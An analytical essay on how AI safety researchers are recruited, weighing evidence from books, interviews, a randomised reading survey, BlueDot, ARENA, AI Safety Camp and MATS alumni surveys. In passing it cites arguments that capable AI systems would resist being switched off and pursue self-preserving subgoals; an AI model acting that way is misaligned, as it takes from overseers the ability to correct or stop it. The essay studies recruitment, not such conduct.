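Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the research organisation Apollo, was given a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. When the grantmaker asked what had mattered most, he named people who already took AI safety seriously, personal grants, MATS, conversations in the San Francisco Bay Area and the funders who backed Apollo. He didn't mention the book, but he spent the following years studying for degrees in computer science and machine learning to prepare for safety work, so the book may have led him to the influences he did name.

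These accounts fit a pattern in which reading makes someone interested and a person or programme later makes the work seem possible, but the evidence is thin. The grantmaker admits to somewhat cherry-picking the people in the post, and works for a team that funds programmes and groups. The question was also about the most important or "counterfactual" influences, which may lead people to think of a chance meeting before a widely available book. However, the eleven interviews come from a different source, and many of those researchers also went through a programme run by MIRI, CHAI or the Future of Humanity Institute.

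### Can arguments change a researcher's mind?

Several researchers have tested persuasion more directly, by making the case for AI risk to people who work on AI and recording their reactions. Vael Gates, who is also one of the eleven interviewees, spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented one argument that very capable systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and another that such systems would have reasons to avoid being switched off, then discussed with each researcher whether each argument was sound.

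*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 82 of 86 researchers replied to a follow-up email five or six months later. Of those who replied, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about 12 people, said it had led them to do something new in their work. If everyone who was not contacted or did not reply had been unaffected, the figures for all 97 researchers would be about 43% and 12%.

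Those are large effects for an hour's conversation, if the answers are accurate. But there was no comparison group, and the person asking had also made the case, so politeness may have raised the numbers. "Something new" could be anything from reading a paper to starting a project. None of the people who took a new action had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. There is no sign that the conversations turned a large share of the 97 researchers into alignment researchers.

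When Gates asked researchers in these discussions whether they would work on alignment, they wanted to know which projects were close to their existing interests and skills. Gates concluded that people hoping to recruit them should offer concrete problems along with the general argument. A popular book is badly suited to this because it can convince a machine-learning researcher that the risk is real without showing them what to work on. Students have less to give up, which may be why so many stories about influential reading begin at school or university.

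Sympathy for the AI risk arguments was somewhat more common among researchers at higher-ranked universities (an absolute rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), and those who found the arguments invalid had a lower h-index on average. Gates made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of these patterns could be due to chance. Still, they are evidence against the idea that the arguments appeal mainly to weaker researchers.

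Researchers also differ in what they enjoy reading. In a small pilot, about 28 researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences rated eight introductions to AI safety. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that machine-learning researchers tend to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones. The pilot measured how much people liked, agreed with and learned from each text, but not whether they changed their minds. A gentler piece may get better ratings because it requires readers to accept less.

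Field's survey is the only one of these studies to test the effect of reading in a randomised experiment. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about advanced technology: an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The control was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention existential risk.

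Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. People reacted similarly to Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario and the magazine article. They rated Russell's essay most favourably.

This is weak evidence that reading doesn't persuade. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could have detected only a large difference between them. On one of the main questions, 77% of respondents already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which left limited room for change. Reading for under five minutes in the middle of a questionnaire is also very different from choosing a book and spending a week with it.

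Many respondents to the survey also hardly knew the basic ideas of alignment research; 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, in which case better explanations should reduce it.

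The correlation was only −0.23, however, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The causation may also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field attended, and they were much more familiar with the terms and much less likely to think the risks overstated. Even a group this small could produce a good part of the correlation. The randomised readings were a better test of whether exposure changes minds, and they showed little change.

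None of this rules out a large effect on recruitment. If a book led one reader in 1,000 to become an alignment researcher, the average opinion of a group of readers would hardly change, and the expected number of recruits in a sample of 87 would be less than 0.1. But 100,000 readers would yield 100 researchers, equal to a sixth of the 600 technical posts that McAleese counted in 2025. Studies of average persuasion are too small and too short to detect effects of this kind.

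### Giving books to olympiad winners

Sending books to a known group of talented students could partly solve this problem, because the sender knows who received a copy and can find out later what they did. The largest such effort with available figures took place in Russia. *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* describes a crowdfunding campaign that led to a print run of 21,000 copies of HPMOR. About 11,000 went to backers, and 400 of the rest went to winners of academic olympiads within a few weeks.

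Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, reported that by January 2025 about 1,500 students and former students had received copies after winning Russian or international olympiads in mathematics, computer science or the natural sciences. More than 60 of them had won medals at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. Some may also have received *The Precipice* or Russell's *Human Compatible*. The organisers had contact details for all 1,500 but almost no time to use them. Some who were still at school had been emailed about a fellowship, but little else had happened.

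For at least two years after the first copies went out, nobody systematically checked whether any of the readers had gone into AI safety. In May 2026 Samin published data on what the winners think of HPMOR. Enjoying the book is a much earlier step than choosing a career. Nanda, for example, read it at 14 and was still planning on finance six years later.

Even a complete record of the winners' careers would be difficult to interpret. If HPMOR led one in 1,000 to become an alignment researcher, the expected number among 1,500 would be 1.5, with about a 22% chance of none. If the rate were one in 100, the expected number would be about 15, which would be hard to miss. But some olympiad winners go into AI safety without free books, and those who received HPMOR had asked for it, so they were probably more interested to begin with. The right comparison would be with winners who asked for a copy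 and didn't get one.

### Why asking researchers can't show what a book did

Like the career interviews, the surveys leave out readers who went on to do something else, a limitation that Rose acknowledges.

A survey of alignment researchers leaves out readers who went into other work, so it can give the same result whether a book had a large effect or none. Suppose a survey finds that 30 of 100 alignment researchers had read *Superintelligence* before they entered the field. If 30% of similar students who went into other work had also read it, then readers were no more likely to enter than anyone else. If only 3% of those other students had read it, readers had about 14 times the odds of entering. Even that difference wouldn't prove that the book was the cause, because students who are already worried about AI are more likely to pick up a book about it.

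A book can also put people off. In the 2020 survey, respondents reported more negative feelings about influences associated with the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, than about others, even though some of these influences had a high net impact. Anyone the ideas had driven away completely would not have been in the sample, so a survey of researchers can't show whether an author's style repels more potential researchers than it attracts.

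Memory distorts these accounts further, because someone telling the story of a career will recall a striking book more easily than months of ordinary conversation, and may give the book a larger role than it had at the time. Open Philanthropy considered the view that people generally overestimate how much particular events shaped their lives, which would be a reason to trust only the largest effects they report. Rose was not sure whether he held that view. But the respondents who changed how they ranked their influences partway through one questionnaire were probably no more consistent about events from five years earlier.

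Self-reports can also understate a book's influence. The *Wait But Why* article that impressed Bajgar drew on the work of Bostrom and of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A reader persuaded by the blog might never have opened *Superintelligence* and so wouldn't name it, even though the book helped shape the argument. Many friends, student groups and podcast guests must also have passed on things they had read. So books may have contributed more than the 15–30% share for writing.

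Finally, the available books change over time. *How to become an AI safety researcher* notes that *Superintelligence* was one of the main books on AI risk when its interviewees were becoming interested, and suggests Russell's *Human Compatible* or Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* for newer readers. Earlier recruits had a mailing list and then LessWrong, and by the early 2020s students were receiving copies of *The Precipice*. A survey of established researchers therefore shows which books were available when they were young, but gives little evidence about which of today's books work best.

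The effects of reading also take years to appear. The median respondent in 2020 had first met these ideas in 2015, and Open Philanthropy estimated that such people took two to four years to come to its advisers' attention. Both of its surveys predate *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on AI risk that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. If its readers also take two to four years, the first researchers it recruits will come to advisers' attention between 2027 and 2029.

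## Do reading groups, courses and part-time projects lead to research careers?

BlueDot looked up what everyone who took one of its courses did next, and a consultancy did the same for three editions of AI Safety Camp. Many participants in both programmes later worked or published in the field, but the evaluators judged that only about 5–10% had entered it because of the programme. That judgement is the weakest part of both studies, because neither followed a comparison group.

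### What participants do

BlueDot's courses grew out of reading groups at Cambridge. In an early version of the alignment course in 2021, 168 participants had an introduction to machine learning, followed by seven weeks of reading and discussion. Each week they read for about two hours and met for an hour and a half in facilitated groups of about five. They could then spend another four weeks on a project. The seven weeks came to about 25 hours, enough to introduce the field's arguments but hardly enough to train a researcher. Later courses take about five hours a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*. University student groups often start newcomers on a similar reading group. Some call it a "fellowship", although it is part-time and has little in common with full-time research fellowships.

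Bootcamps teach technical skills. ARENA's participants write code in pairs in a shared London office, with help from teaching assistants. After an optional week on neural networks, they spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and tests of what models can do, then a final week on a project. In most exercises, they rebuild known methods and results. ML4Good (2026) runs a shorter, broader residential bootcamp, which lasts eight days and takes about 20 people, with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy.

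Participants in SPAR join a part-time research project under a mentor. At AI Safety Camp, a small team forms around a research lead, who proposes the project, writes a plan with the organisers' help and does part of the work. Research leads apply through an open call and don't have to be established researchers. The camp can therefore grow without competing for the few well-known mentors, though its participants may get less guidance from experts.

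Some of these programmes are much harder to get into than others. BlueDot offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants (76%). ML4Good selects about 20 people from 130–150 applications for each bootcamp. ARENA received 571 applications for its course in May and June 2026 and started with 27 participants (under 5%). Because ARENA is so much more selective, a high success rate there would be much less surprising than at BlueDot, regardless of what either course taught.

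### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, published in June 2024, gives the most informative figures for a reading course. Staff estimated from application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles that 18 of the 342 people (5%) were already working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them. About two years later, staff searched for each person's LinkedIn page, website and blog posts, and surveyed alumni. They concluded that 123 people (36%, though BlueDot gives 37%) were working on AI safety roughly full time, an increase of 105.

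To judge how much of the increase the course had caused, BlueDot reviewed the applications. Of the 105, 85 had written that they wanted to work in AI safety and had at least tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot claims only to have helped these people find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had intended a different career or had made no career plans. After comparing those plans with what the 20 had done since, and reading their survey answers, BlueDot believed that most of them would not have been working in AI safety without the course. In its conclusion, however, BlueDot credits the course with all 20.

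Twenty people are 5.8% of the cohort. If "most" meant only 11 of them, the share would be 3.2%.

Even the lower figure could be too high, because some of the 20 might have changed their plans without the course. Anyone who applies to an alignment course already has some interest in the subject, whatever career plans they put on the form. The field was also growing fast, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The figure could also be too low, because some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot doesn't report how many participants had such plans in 2022 and never acted on them.

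The 108 applicants BlueDot rejected would have been a useful but imperfect comparison group, but BlueDot has published no follow-up of them. The 2026 audit found no published follow-up of rejected applicants at any of the 17 programmes.

BlueDot also counted everyone it had offered a place. It had no reliable record of who attended in 2022, so some of the 123 may have missed most of the sessions. It has since started tracking attendance, so a future analysis could check whether people who finished did better than those who dropped out, though finishers are probably keener to begin with.

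The 2022 course cost roughly £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who moved into AI safety and £7,500 for each of the 20. These figures cover all kinds of AI safety work, so the cost per alignment researcher must be higher.

### BlueDot's later claims

BlueDot Impact's more recent claims cover more people but are harder to check. In a 2025 job advertisement, it said it had trained about 5,000 people since 2022, of whom around 1,000 worked in "high-impact jobs". The 5,000 included people who had studied AI policy and biosecurity. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term or explain how it calculated the figure.

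The 25% doesn't necessarily mean a decline from the 36% in the 2022 analysis, because the two figures measure different things. The 36% is the share of everyone offered a place who was working full-time on AI safety about two years later. The 25% is the share of graduates who were in roles BlueDot considers impactful after six months. The 2022 analysis also gave the number of people who were already in the field at the start, so readers can subtract them, which they can't do for the 25%.

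The 25% figure, like the total of nearly 1,000 AI safety careers, is hard to reconcile with McAleese's headcount. BlueDot Impact says more than 10,000 people have taken its courses, and 25% of them would be about 2,500. Perhaps far fewer than 10,000 graduated, or the 25% describes only recent courses. The older analysis is much better evidence, although it covers only one cohort.

### Student groups

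University groups topped the list of influences in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, but that survey can't show how many group members became researchers. Retrospectives by the groups themselves provide only some of this information. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members of their group went into AI safety roles in one academic year. They call it an outlier year and advise other groups to look for talented people in the introductory programme and invest heavily in them. That is a lot of placements for one university, but groups with a good year have more reason to write a retrospective. A group that concentrates on its most promising members will also tend to have successful alumni even if it teaches them little.

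Kairos, which supports such groups, raised $50 million in 2026 based on a retrospective study of around 80 student organisers, which Kairos described as "shallow". With a sample that small, a finding that half of them had entered the field would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Organisers are also the most committed members of their groups, so their careers are a poor guide to those of people who only attend a reading group.

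### Bootcamps

All 29 participants in ARENA's January–February 2026 course answered its surveys, as did all 26 who finished the next one in June. That rules out non-response bias, but ARENA gives the second questionnaire on the last day of the course, which is too early to learn much about careers.

By the last day of the June course, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes. ARENA credits itself with two of these and calls them "counterfactual placements", although neither person had been hired yet. In the earlier course, four participants were in hiring processes, and ARENA credits itself with one. So the two courses had led to no confirmed jobs, and to three hiring processes by ARENA's count. Another 37 of the 55 participants were applying for roles or planned to, so a survey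 a year later might find a much larger effect.

The surveys are better evidence that people learned something. In the June course, participants' average rating of their own competence rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing language models. They were not tested, and may have rated themselves generously after five enjoyable weeks with a friendly group. They also estimated that learning the content of the four taught weeks on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. If they are right, ARENA saved each of them between five and six weeks.

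That saving is small compared with the length of a research career, but it assumes that participants would otherwise have studied the material alone. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed. Another doubted that they would have learned even 10% of it alone. People like them might not have learned the material without ARENA.

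Many of ARENA's participants already had research experience. Twelve of the 26 in the June course had a doctorate or were working on one, and eight had earlier experience in AI safety. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme.

ML4Good expects less of its applicants, but it still looks for people who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or serious reading. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp* is by one such participant, a project manager with no background in machine learning. The participant had learned about AI safety mostly from books, articles and podcasts, and wanted to find out whether the arguments for AI risk held up in discussion with people who took them seriously.

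In 2026 ML4Good published an impact assessment it had prepared for a funding application. According to a staff member, it includes the alumni survey's response rate, an attempt to account for alumni who did not reply, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, though not before the bootcamps ran. This is better practice than most programmes follow, but without a comparison group ML4Good can't separate the effect of a week's teaching from what applicants would have done anyway. It aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

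A bootcamp costs ML4Good about €30,000, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. If each bootcamp brought just one extra person into the field, the cost per extra person would match the upper end of the best-known estimate for AI Safety Camp.

### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

That estimate comes from Arb Research, a consultancy that assessed AI Safety Camp in January 2024. The camp's organisers commissioned the work. Of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit, only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

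Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Yagudin wrote the assessment with Sam Holton. According to one of the camp's organisers, Holton led the investigation and had no connection with the camp. The assessment presents Leech, then a doctoral student in AI, as representative of the researchers the camp produces. Holton writes that he had expected to find hardly anyone whose path had really changed, and was surprised by how many he found. That counts against deliberate favouritism, but the result depends on several judgement calls, and Yagudin, Leech and the organisers could all comment on a draft.

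Arb first surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of them replied, about 10%. Four of the 24 (17%) thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, though a later passage in the assessment says five. Another eight felt it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer, so 17% is probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

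To avoid depending on replies, Arb also looked up the publications of 101 participants from camps 4 to 6, which all ran online. Of these, 21 (20.8%) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one piece afterwards, not counting the camp project or any work that followed from it. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. One was Fabien Roger, who had gone on to Redwood Research.

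Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and estimated with 70% confidence that a future camp would convert 5–10% of its participants. The rate is somewhat less certain than that range suggests, because a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15% could plausibly produce eight conversions out of 101 by chance, even if there were no doubt about whom to count.

Arb warns that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so someone who began publishing afterwards may not have needed it. Removing experienced researchers doesn't solve this problem, because beginners who apply to a research camp are looking for a way into the field and might have found another. If half of the eight would have done so, the rate falls to 4%. A single publication is also much less than a research career.

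The method may also miss some people. One alumnus wrote that the project they began at the camp was still continuing at Apollo two years later, and that without the camp they might never have entered the field. Arb left out work that followed from camp projects, so someone like this could have a productive career without being counted. The count of eight may also leave out experienced researchers who changed their subject because of the camp.

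BlueDot's 5.8% falls inside Arb's range of 5–10%, which is mildly reassuring, but the two studies measured different things. BlueDot counted people in full-time AI safety work who had not planned on it, and Arb counted people with a first publication and little research experience. Both then relied on someone's opinion of what those people would otherwise have done.

### The cost of a new researcher

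Arb estimated that the camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. The calculation has three inputs:

cost per new researcher = annual budget ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

The organisers had proposed budgets from $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Arb assumed about 100 participants a year whatever the budget, which gives a cost of $600 to $3,000 each. If 5% of them became researchers, the camp would produce five a year, at $12,000 each on the smallest budget and $60,000 each on the largest. If 10% did, it would produce ten, at $6,000 or $30,000 each.

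Arb's headline range uses the middle two of these four results, which pair the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one. This pairing would make sense if a larger budget raised the camp's conversion rate, but Arb has no evidence that it does. The full range from Arb's assumptions is $6,000 to $60,000.

The table repeats the calculation with the other conversion rates that Arb reports.

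| Conversion rate | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (4 of all 249 participants) | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% (low end of Arb's estimate) | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% (8 of the 101 people Arb looked up) | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% (high end of Arb's estimate) | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% (21 of the 101) | $2,900 | $14,000 |

Within Arb's preferred ranges, the budget affects the answer most, because it varies fivefold and the conversion rate only twofold. But the conversion rate is the bigger source of doubt. The organisers know what they spend, while Arb's own counts differ by a factor of 13 and nobody can look up the true rate. If the same money supported 50 participants instead of 100, every figure in the table would double.

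Arb compared its estimate with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals who want to work on AI safety. The fund paid about $53,000 to train one person for a year. Arb argued that the camp would produce researchers for a similar amount or less, even if every such grant produced one who would not otherwise have joined. This holds for most of the table's estimates, but not for the large budget at a rate of 5% or below. The grants may also go to people who are closer to a first job, so a funder might need to fund both the camp and the grants.

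Arb then compares paying about $80,000 to support an existing researcher for a year with paying about $40,000 to create a new one. The $40,000 is a cautious estimate, since it is above Arb's own headline range. Arb tentatively prefers creating the new researcher, because a university or company may later pay that person's salary. If the field is limited by funding, though, new researchers will compete for the same grants and produce little extra work.

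The value of a camp can depend as much on what recruits do later as on the cost of recruiting them. In reply to a reader, Holton supposed that a new researcher cost $30,000 and would work for ten years, which gives 333 years of research per million dollars. He then valued each year's work 20% less than the year before, which reduces ten years to about 4.5, and counted only half of the recruits as scientists, which lowered the result to about 75 years. A three-year delay before they started work would halve that, to under 40. Together, these adjustments reduce the estimate by almost nine-tenths without any change in the conversion rate, and it still leaves out the researchers' salaries.

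### The dispute over the camp's papers

When the camp ran short of money, supporters and critics argued on the EA Forum and LessWrong about whether funders should keep it running. One critic had heard from colleagues that the early camps were good but saw little reason to believe the current ones were, and thought the publication record was evidence against them. A defender replied that the list of publications had only eight papers since the first camp in 2018, so the early camps had not published at a high rate either. The defender also doubted that the number of papers was a good measure of such a programme's quality.

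The organisers replied that the list covered only papers directly from camp projects. They don't push participants to publish, and they think most of the value lies in what people learn. They pointed to about 50 research outputs, including forum posts, and to later papers by alumni such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo. They accepted that camp participants are on average less strong than those at MATS, but argued that a lower bar lets them find people whom the selective programmes miss, some of whom later get into MATS.

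Judging a training programme by what its participants do later is reasonable, and eight papers are weak evidence either way. But this defence makes the camp harder to test, because later careers depend on much else. The organisers' list of posts held by alumni, which Arb reproduces, has about 47 entries, including at least 13 founders, two of whom founded Arb, and 11 interns or scholars. The list doesn't show how many people hold these posts or how many of them the camp helped.

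One organiser said that a fall in papers, grants and jobs per participant at later camps would have been worrying. The organisers could easily check for this every year. The check would show whether the camp was getting worse, but not whether it had ever caused anyone to become a researcher.

A participant in the 2021–22 camp found it less useful than MATS but guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper. If so, the camp could be the better use of money even if it is much less effective per person. But this is one person's guess, and the two programmes mostly serve people at different stages.

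### Training researchers or sorting them

A short programme can help produce researchers in two ways. It can train or persuade people who would not otherwise have done research. It can also sort people, by showing them whether they like the work and helping later programmes identify who is good at it.

The organisers of these programmes often describe selecting promising people as part of their purpose. BlueDot says it aims to identify and support people who could have a very large impact. ML4Good looks for applicants who want to move on to a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 2025 course in Sydney and Melbourne that taught ARENA's material over 14 Saturdays to prepare people for the full-time research programmes MATS and LASR. Nineteen of its 21 participants finished, a high rate for a course of that length.

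Few participants in Apart Research's hackathons, short events at which teams attempt a research project, go on to a fellowship with Apart or a placement elsewhere. By November 2025, its 45 hackathons had attracted more than 5,000 participants, who had submitted 485 reports. Apart had also supported 105 research fellows, who had 22 peer-reviewed publications between them, and it counted 30 placements at other organisations. That is about one fellow for every 48 participants and one placement for every 167. Hackathons look like a very inefficient way to train researchers, but they may be a cheap way to find the few people worth training.

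Conversion rates don't measure whether a programme helps people find projects that suit them. Arb treats a research field's productivity as the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their individual productivity, and how well they are matched to projects. It tried to measure the camp's effect only on the number of researchers. A camp that added nobody to the field could still help by directing people to more suitable projects, but it would score zero under Arb's method.

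Sorting is useful only if a programme learns something about people that their applications did not show, and if someone then uses that information. There is a little evidence on both points. In BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, staff identified strong participants by asking facilitators to highlight them and by checking who had missed at most one session. The application process partly matched the facilitators' choices. But staff described both facilitators' choices and attendance as "highly lossy proxies for impact", and knew of many high-impact participants whom neither measure had identified. Facilitators had probably seen little of participants' research ability, because they had only led a few discussions.

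A part-time project should reveal more about participants, because they have to do some research. In Arb's survey, 14 of 20 respondents had listed their camp project on later applications, so most of them thought it would help. Only two believed it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. Neither Arb nor the camp has tested whether employers and fellowships select better people when they can see a camp project.

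Sorting also means that some people should leave. ARENA's June participants became more confident that AI safety was the right field for them (their average rating rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10), but ARENA considers it equally useful when someone learns the opposite. A person who finds out in eight days that they dislike alignment research saves themselves, and perhaps a mentor, a lot of time, yet counts as a failure in every placement rate. A programme could identify these cases by asking participants before and after whether they plan to apply for research roles, and then asking those who decided to leave, a year later, whether they are glad they did.

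## What have full-time mentored fellowships produced?

Three of the main fellowships report that 75% to 90% of their alumni work in AI safety, compared with 36% for BlueDot's 2022 course after two years. Fellows have also written hundreds of papers and founded several research organisations. But the programmes compiled almost all of these figures themselves, mostly without explaining how. The best-documented job figure comes from a 2024 MATS survey, and even there the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%.

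### The early programmes of MIRI and CFAR

The first programmes of this kind were short and mainly served one employer. In 2015 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, ran a three-week summer training for prospective AI safety researchers with funding from MIRI. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*, the training led to one full-time and two part-time research hires. These hires mattered a good deal because MIRI had only six research fellows at the start of 2017.

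One attendee was Scott Garrabrant, who was finishing a doctorate in mathematics and joined MIRI that December. He led its work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. CFAR (2017) reported that MIRI's director, Nate Soares, considered this the institute's most important result of the previous five years. Another attendee, the logic student Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had assumed he needed several more years of study before he could contribute. He later worked with MIRI as a research associate.

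CFAR chose these favourable examples to illustrate its own impact, and Garrabrant had made progress on MIRI's problems before he attended. Neither organisation seems to have published what the other attendees went on to do.

The 2016 programme lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, from undergraduates to assistant professors. It began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a two-day course on MIRI's research, and set aside only three days for joint research, which makes it closer to a bootcamp than to an apprenticeship. From 2018 MIRI and CFAR also ran workshops of four and a half days to recruit programmers for technical alignment work. MIRI (2019) described these workshops as the usual source of its hires and job trials, and held eight that year. CFAR reported that MIRI had hired six graduates, with more on the way, which is less than one per workshop.

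### How a MATS fellowship works

MATS gives fellows far more time for research, and its mentors come from many organisations. Applicants choose which mentors to apply to, the mentors rank their applicants, and MATS makes offers from the top of each list. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers, according to the MATS selection site.

Each fellow works on a project with a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. MATS provides an office, meals, help with housing, and a research manager who helps to plan the project and deal with obstacles. Fellows can then apply for a funded, mentored extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Winter 2024* reports that roughly 80% of extension applicants were accepted in recent rounds. Someone who takes the longest extension gets about 15 months of paid research in total.

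Johannes Treutlein combined a fellowship with other routes into alignment research. He joined MATS in summer 2022 under Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, and they wrote a paper together on the risks of AI systems that predict the world. Treutlein then began a doctorate at CHAI, and since 2024 he has worked on alignment at Anthropic. As with Alex Turner, several institutions could be credited with his success. He appears in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, which features satisfied alumni, so his case doesn't show how fellows typically fare.

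MATS now runs three rounds a year. According to MATS, the autumn 2026 round was the first to offer tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. As these fellows become alumni, the share of alumni working "in the field" will become a less accurate measure of how many do alignment research.

### The 2024 alumni survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of about 157 eligible alumni, 72 (46%) replied. Of those 72, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%, or 56 people.

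The survey gives no information about the other 85 alumni, but it does limit what the overall share could have been:

share in the field = (56 + non-respondents in the field) ÷ 157

| Assumption about the 85 who didn't reply | Share of all 157 in the field |
|---|---|
| None was in the field | 36% |
| They were half as likely as respondents to be in it | 57% |
| They were as likely as respondents to be in it | 78% |
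| All were in the field | 90% |

Neither extreme is plausible. People who had left the field probably had less reason to reply, so the true share was probably below 78%. But it could have been below half only if at most about 26% of the non-respondents were in the field, a third of the rate among respondents. That gap would mean a severe response bias. So more than half of these early alumni were probably doing alignment research in 2024, but the survey can't show how many more.

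The possible ranges for other outcomes are just as wide. Thirty-five respondents had alignment jobs or internships, so the share of all alumni who did is between 22% and 76%. Counting forum posts, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, so the share of all alumni who had is between 31% and 85%. MATS could narrow these ranges by looking alumni up, as BlueDot did. MATS said in 2024 that it was already researching where each alumnus worked and would publish the results separately.

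The 29% who were independent researchers are hard to classify, because they could include both someone with a year's grant and a clear research agenda and someone who writes forum posts between job applications. One respondent had spent years applying for AI safety posts and found short-term grants too stressful. Another had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere and was working on an AI Safety Camp project, although people usually do such programmes before MATS. Just over half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, so at most about 25 of the 72 reported getting a job this way.

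A safety fellowship can also train people who go on to make AI more capable. Only one of the 72 respondents reported doing capabilities work, and two more alumni of these rounds reported it too late to be included in the main results. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes all three describing their jobs. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of them combined this with alignment work. The third worked on safety-related start-ups at an incubator. Three is a small number even if all of them count as capabilities researchers, but people in such jobs may have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme.

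Eighty-two percent of respondents called the peers they met at MATS the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Almost two-thirds had met a research collaborator there. The less useful mentors tended to have very little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring, which may limit how far MATS can grow without getting worse.

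A few alumni thought MATS had set them back. One, a former machine-learning engineer, thought they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved. People with bad experiences may be less likely to answer the programme's survey, so these complaints could be more common than they appear.

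### MATS's figures since 2024

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The MATS selection site reports the results but not the response rate, so the calculation above can't be repeated for this survey.

The site's table shows how respondents thought MATS had helped them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from a mentor and 13 individual support from staff. The commentary ranks skills lower, which is right only if the résumé, connections and reference answers are combined. Together they total 75 mentions, though some people probably named more than one. Even in the table, skills lead the résumé by only two mentions. The 2024 survey gives the table some support, since 49% of alumni credited MATS with improving their skills when they applied for jobs and 38% with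 giving them credentials that employers could recognise.

The site's employment figures are unusable. For 106 of the respondents, it gives the percentage of each cohort at AI safety organisations and at frontier labs. Together, these percentages imply that 101 of the 106 worked at a safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 worked at both. In September 2025 McAleese counted only 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, so it is hard to believe that 86 people who answered a MATS survey in the same quarter all worked at frontier labs. The site doesn't define either category, and its commentary gives a lower range for safety organisations than its table does.

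When MATS advertised its summer 2026 round, it reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security. The cut-off gives people time to find a job. MATS now reports 75% on its website, with no cut-off. The share is probably lower because many recent participants have had little time to look for work, not because older alumni have been leaving. MATS had trained 446 people when it advertised the summer round and has now trained 631, so nearly 30% of all participants have joined since then.

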